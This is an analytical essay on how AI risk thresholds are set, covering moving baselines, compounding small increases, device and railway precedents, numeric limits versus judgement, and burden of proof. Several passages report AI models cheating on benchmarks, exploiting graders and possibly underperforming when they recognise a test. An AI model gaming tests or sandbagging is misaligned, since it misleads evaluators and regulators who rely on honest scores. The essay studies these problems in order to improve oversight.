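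Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would add little risk. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and now deals with competitors in an appendix. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

These clauses have a sensible motive, because strict safeguards cost money, drive away customers, and achieve less if an attacker can use another company's model. But a company rarely knows enough about a rival's model to be sure that it is equally capable and less protected. The EU's reference models largely avoid this problem because a developer must have detailed knowledge of the model it uses for comparison.

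Even with perfect information, total risk stays level only under certain conditions. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. Accidents such as harmful medical advice depend on how many people use poorly protected models, so they increase when a second company relaxes its safeguards. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent.

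Meta's February 2025 framework creates another problem because a model reaches its critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker who can't get one can use the other, so neither model reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some countries would hold each mine liable.

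OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival is a useful protection. If every developer made it, the one with the weakest safeguards could never relax them, because it would have no weaker rival to cite as justification. But a developer that made no such promise could keep lowering its safeguards, and the others could lower theirs to just above its level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes an even worse version, in which companies count the risk they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, so each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

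### People as the reference

Human performance looks like a steadier reference than an existing system, because no developer controls it. But Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that comparisons with people are often not rigorous or transparent enough to be meaningful. A legal standard would have to specify who the people are, how long they have and which tools they may use. If they may use AI, the human reference rises whenever AI improves.

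On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed using people as the reference for an upper limit. Their statement for OpenAI calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure, and leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

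They don't define "how far", which could mean the number of tasks at which AI beats people. Counting those tasks requires only ranking AI against people on each one. But AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics and, in METR's tests, is still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A ban on systems that beat people at any one task would cover pocket calculators, while a ban on systems that beat people at every task would exempt a system with one trivial weakness. Counting tasks doesn't solve this either, because the count depends on how finely someone divides them.

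"How far" could instead mean the size of the lead, which requires a scale that, unlike percentiles, continues above the best person. Elo ratings in chess do this, with the best programs rated around 3,600 and the human record at 2,882. But programs and top players hardly ever meet in rated games, so their ratings come from separate pools. The gap between the ratings is therefore a poor measure of the lead, and a large lead in chess is not dangerous in any case.

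Perplexity doesn't help with this part of the proposal. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still far behind them at most work.

Altman and Brockman want a limit because they worry that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. That concern suggests a more workable limit, based on whether particular overseers, with their usual tools, can catch a system that misbehaves. Evaluators could plant known faults in a system's work and count how many the overseers find. The limit would be a minimum share of faults found, and applying it would not require measuring the system's intelligence.

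For dangerous abilities such as finding software flaws, the limits could rise through a series of human references, for example the best individual, then ten experts working for a month, then a hundred experts working for a year. At each stage, evaluators would only have to judge whether the system outperformed that person or group. The series could continue well above any individual's ability, and the steps would not have to be equal. Testing against a hundred experts would be very expensive, so evaluators would probably have to estimate what the larger groups could do.

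The proposal therefore needs only a ranking on each task that matters and a decision about which references to use. But because the limits can "evolve", that decision has to be made repeatedly, and each new limit could look like a small change from the last.

### How small steps add up

Increases much smaller than the 20 per cent in the earlier example also compound. If a rule allows each new model to be up to 5 per cent riskier than the one before, risk can rise by 63 per cent over ten compliant models (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). At Anthropic's recent pace, ten releases might take only about a year.

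*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. Percentages also hide how much harm each increase adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. It recommends stating increases in absolute terms, which solves that problem, but total risk would still grow if each new model could add the same absolute amount.

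A standard can drift even without numbers, because "not noticeably different" isn't transitive. Each rod in a row can look as long as the next even when the first and last clearly differ in length. In 1956 R. Duncan Luce gave the example of 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between neighbouring cups but still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

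Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, each item has a hidden value u, and people notice that A exceeds B only if

u(A) − u(B) > δ

where δ is the smallest difference they can detect. Suppose three successive models have danger levels of 100, 104 and 108, and evaluators can detect only differences greater than 5. The second model is not noticeably more dangerous than the first, nor the third than the second, but the third is noticeably more dangerous than the first. A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor would let all three through.

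Luce also showed that comparisons with other items can reveal an order that direct comparison misses. In the example, the third model is noticeably more dangerous than the first but the second is not, so the third must be more dangerous than the second. Evaluators can therefore detect some drift by comparing each new model with several older ones.

Larger tests reduce δ, but a developer that only has to show "no noticeable difference" benefits from a small, noisy test, like the one with 200 cases. A better rule would require the developer to show that any increase is below a stated margin, so that a poor test counts against it.

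### Fixed and moving references

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. If the baseline includes those models, each new model can look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The table shows what would change each reference discussed so far.

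| Reference | What moves it |
|---|---|
| The technology of 2023 | Nothing |
| The developer's previous model | Each new release |
| The best model anyone can download | Each stronger open release, and never back down |
| A rival's less protected model | The rival's decisions |
| People without AI | Education and training, slowly |
| People with AI | Progress in AI |

A fixed reference prevents drift. If no model could be more than 5 per cent riskier than the first one, the second step in the example would already break the rule. But fixed references become harder to use over time. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which outsiders can't test them. A regulator would have to keep a working copy of any model it used as a reference. For uplift trials, it is also increasingly hard to find people whose skills and habits AI hasn't already changed.

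A fixed reference also can't show how much harm one company would prevent by withholding a model, which may be little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. A moving reference is therefore suitable for estimating the effect of one company's decision, and a fixed one for tracking how much total risk has grown. A regulator could use both, allowing small steps from one model to the next but requiring a full assessment once the total change since a fixed date exceeds a limit.

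### Evidence from medical devices and railways

Since 1976, most medical devices that need review in the United States have reached the market through "substantial equivalence". The manufacturer shows that a new device has the same intended use as one already legally on sale, called the predicate, and is as safe and effective. The manufacturer usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The new device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

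In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the predicates of a metal hip implant that its maker, DePuy, had recalled in 2010. The chain covered 95 devices over more than five decades, including some early implants that surgeons had abandoned because they failed so often. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that clearance based on predicates doesn't establish that a device is safe or effective, partly because nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale in 1976.

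Most cleared devices never have a serious recall, so the system works tolerably for simple products. But faults in a reference device do seem to carry over to devices cleared by comparison with it. In 2023, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues found that devices with a seriously recalled predicate were about six times as likely to have a serious recall as similar devices whose predicates had not been seriously recalled.

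The EU's reference models share some of these weaknesses. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, much like the devices of 1976. References can also form chains, because a model that skipped outside testing can complete the developer's own assessment and become the next reference. A developer can also use different references for different risks. A new model might be no better at biology than one older model and no better at hacking than another, even though no earlier model combined the two abilities. The US Food and Drug Administration rejects a similar practice, "split predicates", in which a manufacturer cites one device for the intended use and another for the technology.

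If a reference model loses its status under the Code, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full requirements to the newer model. The American system is less strict on this point, because recalling a predicate doesn't automatically undo the clearance of the devices that relied on it.

Railways offer a more encouraging precedent. The French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. It allows no increase in overall risk, however small, so if engineers measure risk accurately, each replacement maintains or raises the standard. Rail travel has become much safer, but better signalling and other rules also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GAMAB. The European railway standard that describes GAMAB also describes a German principle that uses a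 fixed reference, limiting the risk from a new system to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

The word "overall" in the railway standard allows one hazard to increase if others decrease by more. Engineers can make that trade-off because they measure all the hazards in expected deaths and have long accident records. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and scores for biology and hacking have no common unit, so the EU is right to compare models one risk at a time.

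A new train does the same job as the old one. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration encouraged medical device manufacturers to use newer predicates because devices had become safer. But developers build new AI models to be more capable, so using a newer model as the reference usually permits more dangerous abilities. Regulators could apply the railway principle to the risk that remains after safeguards rather than to capability. A stronger model would then be acceptable only if its safeguards had improved enough to offset its new abilities. That would be hard to show for any model, and especially for an open-weight one, because users can remove many of its safeguards and the developer can't recall it.

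## Do numerical limits bind developers better than judgements?

A rule that requires safeguards to offset a model's new abilities can set a number in advance, or it can describe the aim in words and let an official, a court or the developer judge each case. A number looks more binding because a developer can reinterpret a word like "significantly" but not a figure like 10²⁶.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, using "standard" more narrowly than in "threshold standard". "Drive no faster than 70 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by timing, since lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts and courts work out what a standard requires afterwards.

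Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, because lawmakers first have to find out which speeds are safe. Under a standard, though, every driver has to guess what a court would decide, and every court has to work out again what is safe. The extra work of writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, as it does on the roads.

This argument fits frontier AI models poorly, because developers release relatively few of them, the models differ a lot, and lawmakers learn about many of the dangers only after writing the law. The stronger case for a numerical limit is that developers can plan around it, outsiders can check it easily, and a company that exceeds it has little room to argue. Leaving the judgement to a court is also a bad idea if the harm can't be undone, although an agency that judges each model before release would avoid that problem.

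### Numbers and distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict quantification mainly when outsiders don't trust their judgement. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers also made sophisticated calculations, but they belonged to a secure elite and could use them with more discretion.

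AI developers are in a similar position to the Corps, because competitors, governments and the public all have reasons to doubt a company's opinion of its own product. A number would reduce that distrust. But the Corps could still favour a project by choosing which benefits to count, and whoever builds a capability index has similar choices.

In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described what people can lose through commensuration, their term for comparing unlike things on a common metric. It turns differences in kind into differences in amount, and whatever doesn't fit the metric tends to drop out of the decision. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. Planners tried to include the residents' loss among the project's costs. The Yavapai objected to the attempt itself because they didn't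 think of their land as having a price.

An index that combines biology with programming has a milder version of this problem. But putting different things on a common scale can also help people with little power, because they can challenge a published calculation more easily than an official's private opinion.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that using an indicator to make decisions corrupts the indicator and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For instance, if officials reward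 schools for test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test. The scores then become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the pupils get a worse education.

Neither law gives the size of the effect, which depends largely on whether it is easier to change the measurement than what it measures, as it probably would be with pretraining loss.

Volkswagen, like a developer under a capability limit, wanted its diesel cars to get a low reading. For years, their software recognised the official American emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Once researchers had measured these emissions, the company couldn't plausibly dispute that the cars broke the limit. It could have defended itself more easily if the law had required only "reasonable" emissions. An AI model that recognises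 a test could also underperform on it, but evaluators have no equally simple way to measure the model's capabilities outside tests.

### Montana's speed law

Montana has twice had a speed law without a numerical limit. According to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, the state had a "reasonable and prudent" law from 1955 until a national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect in 1974. It returned to the old law in 1995, after the national limit ended. The law's actual wording was "reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account such things as traffic, brakes and the view ahead (Montana Code Annotated, *Speed restrictions*, 1997).

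In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry and almost empty. The officer gave him a ticket but never said what speed would have been reasonable. When the case reached the state's highest court, the judges asked the Attorney General how fast someone could drive on a dry, quiet interstate on a clear day and be sure of obeying the law. He couldn't name a speed, and he agreed that the state's 190 or so patrol officers each had to use their own judgement.

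In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the state's speed provision by four votes to three. The majority held that ordinary drivers couldn't know what the limit was, and that the law left a question of public policy to individual officers and juries. It also objected that the law listed several factors without specifying how to weigh them. AI developers' safety policies often rely on test results, expert opinion and staff surveys, also without specifying how much each counts.

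Chief Justice Turnage dissented, saying that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. Justice Regnier thought 85 was clearly too fast for that road, given its hills, sharp curves and frost damage. So the judges disagreed even about whether the case was borderline.

A day later the court decided another of Stanko's appeals, also titled *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), about driving over the crests of hills at 117 and 121 miles per hour. This time all seven judges upheld his convictions. The offence was reckless driving, which Montana defined only in words, as "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. The court held that a law isn't too vague just because some marginal cases are hard to classify. The two officers had slightly different thresholds in mind, one above 110 and the other near 120, but the difference hardly mattered at Stanko's speeds.

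The Attorney General then asked the legislature for fixed limits, as *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported, and the legislature adopted them in 1999. Montana now uses both approaches. *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties* gives a limit of 80 mph on interstates outside larger urban areas, and says drivers must also keep to a speed that is reasonable for the conditions. Drivers can know the maximum in advance, and the reasonableness requirement covers ice and fog. The EU's AI Act similarly combines a compute threshold with the Commission's power to designate models below it.

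The Montana ruling is an imperfect guide to AI law because it protects ordinary people from criminal punishment they couldn't foresee. The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that business regulation faces a less strict test, partly because companies can study the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. A threshold defined in words might therefore survive a legal challenge, but two officials could still apply it differently.

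### Borderline cases and arbitrary lines

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases that further facts can't settle. The Montana court knew that Stanko was driving at 85 mph, and a more precise measurement wouldn't have helped it decide whether that speed was reasonable. With more testing, evaluators could likewise measure precisely how much a model helps a novice and still disagree about whether it helps "significantly".

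An exact limit removes the vagueness by picking a point in the borderline region. Critics are right that the exact point is arbitrary, since a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 1 per cent fewer, but the region isn't arbitrary. For example, nearly everyone agrees that 30 miles per hour is safe on an empty motorway and that 150 isn't. Limits of 70 and 75 are both consistent with those judgements, and drivers benefit from having one settled limit rather than arguing about which speeds are safe.

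According to supervaluationism, one of the main philosophical theories of vagueness, a vague sentence is definitely true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. "150 is too fast" is definitely true, while "75 is too fast" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Lawmakers who set a limit choose one of the reasonable lines so that everyone uses the same one. On this view, the problem with 10²⁶ is that dangerous models may come to need much less compute, which would leave the line outside the borderline region.

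A limit on a capability score also has borderline cases, because measurement error can make it unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold of doubling the rate of progress is one example.

Even an exact limit may not be enforced. EU countries promised in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income. In 2003 both France and Germany were over the limit, and nobody seriously disputed it, but the EU's finance ministers suspended the enforcement procedure against them.

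### Choosing which score to report

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how AI companies respond to a prominent score. It examined about 2 million contests and 243 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

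Picking the highest score from several versions of a model exaggerates its quality even if the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

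In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the gap between the identical entries was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also said that the simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. (The paper is inconsistent about these gains, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.) LMArena estimated that 50 private tests would raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived.

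Fresh votes do seem to correct for luck, as the operators say, but they can't correct a score earned by a different version of a model from the one released. The version of Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. By September 2025 LMArena was restricting the leaderboard to generally available models and keeping a public log of changes to its methods.

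Under a legal limit, a developer would want to report its lowest score. Suppose the limit is 150, a model's true score is 154, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest result, it can expect a score of about 149.4, which is below the limit. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to report every result, or by retesting the model on new questions.

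Numerical limits also depend on tests that models can cheat on. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes a program that scored 100 per cent on six of the eight without solving any tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that 22 models passed 41.5 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A limit of 35 per cent would therefore cover the average model only if passes gained by cheating counted. Deciding whether to count them takes judgement, because a model that finds a published solution online has cheated on the test but could still be useful to an attacker. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, so the problem may be getting smaller.

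### Thresholds that move, experts who disagree

As their models improved, developers have often revised the thresholds and safeguards they had defined in words. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring the security measures in those safeguards to protect against some kinds of insider. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025, eight months after reporting that GPT-4o had marginally reached its "medium" level for written persuasion.

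Some changes made the policies stricter. Google DeepMind, for example, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The companies also gave reasons for loosening their policies, and some were good. OpenAI argued that its usage rules were a better way to deal with persuasion. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because its old commitment was inconvenient, since the company making the change also benefits from it.

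Numerical limits are harder to change unnoticed than judgements. If California raised its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, the change would be public, whereas a company can reinterpret "significantly" in an internal meeting without changing the wording of its policy.

Independent experts would remove the conflict of interest, but they don't always agree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and more than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A larger repeat in 2021 had similar results. When the committees agreed, they had usually both rejected the paper. Experts on dangerous capabilities may likewise agree about clearly harmless models and disagree about those near a threshold.

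Discussion doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and people with excellent forecasting records debate the risk of human extinction over several months. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Thresholds for particular abilities are easier to test than predictions of extinction, so disagreement about them should be smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it properly.

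### How examination boards set a pass mark

Examination boards also have to turn expert opinion into a number, and many use a method that the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Each panellist's estimates add up to the mark they expect the candidate to get, and the average of these totals becomes the pass mark. In modern versions, panellists usually revise their estimates after discussing them and seeing how real candidates did.

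Suppose three biologists use the method to decide what score on a four-question test would indicate that an AI system is just able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Question 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Question 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Question 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Expected mark out of 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

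The threshold is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5 per cent, but individual experts would have set it anywhere from 50 to 75 per cent. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, and would fall to about 3.6 with twelve experts and the same spread of opinion.

A large panel can therefore produce a fairly stable number that may still be wrong. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own pupils would do on a science test. They weren't very accurate about their classes as a whole, and they were worse at predicting the borderline pupils, whom the method depends on. In 2008 Marije Verheggen and colleagues found that panellists tended to set a higher standard on questions they could answer themselves. A panel of the US National Academy of Education had already called the method fundamentally flawed in 1993, after studying its use in national school tests. Other testing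 specialists strongly disagreed, and the method remains common in professional licensing.

Setting a pass mark by estimating what a borderline candidate would get right would be harder for AI. Teachers have taught borderline pupils, but nobody has seen an AI system that is known to be just barely dangerous. People who can answer hard questions can usually answer the easy ones too, but AI systems are less predictable, so an expert's estimate of what a borderline system would get right may be badly off. A total mark can also hide a failure at one stage of the procedure.

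A related method, called contrasting groups, uses real candidates instead of an imaginary one. Experts sort them into those who deserve to pass and those who don't, then look for the score that best separates the two groups. For AI, uplift trials could separate models that clearly help novices from models that clearly don't. There are few such trials, and none on the newest models when a developer has to decide about them. The method still seems better, because it bases the threshold on observed results.

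Under either method, the experts would make their judgement before anyone knew the new model's score, so a developer couldn't adjust the threshold to suit the result, as it can now. The experts would have to repeat the exercise whenever the test changed.

### Who has to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as whether the limit is stated in numbers or words. Suppose the limit is again 150, the standard error is 3 points, and whoever bears the burden must reach 95 per cent confidence.

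| | Restrictions start at | A model scoring 148 | A model scoring 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator has to show the model is above 150 | about 155 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Both sides accept the score as it is | 150 | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| Developer has to show the model is below 150 | about 145 | Restricted | Restricted |

Moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer lowers the effective limit by about 10 points, or roughly four months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. The effect is likely to be larger with a worded threshold, because more cases are ambiguous. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as dangerous because it couldn't rule out that it was. A regulator who had to prove that Opus 4 met the threshold would probably have failed.

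For severe dangers, the developer should usually bear the burden of proof, because it has the model, the data and the staff. But small companies may be unable to afford the tests, even when their models are harmless. The EU reduces this problem by putting the burden only on developers whose models exceed its compute threshold.

To check a numerical limit, an outsider needs to know not only the score but also which version of the test the developer used, whether it tested the same model that it plans to release, and what happened in the runs it didn't report. They also need the transcripts, which can show whether a model cheated. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search the logs of its own evaluations, and found models that had obtained the solutions or exploited the grading. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026)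 calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it.

A checker who reviews a judgement needs different records. The most useful would be each expert's estimate from before the group discussion, because these may have varied widely even if the group's conclusion was unanimous. The checker should also see the criteria as they were written before the results, the evidence the company withheld from the public, and any dissenting opinions. Earlier versions of the policy matter too, since a model may satisfy the current wording only because the company changed it.
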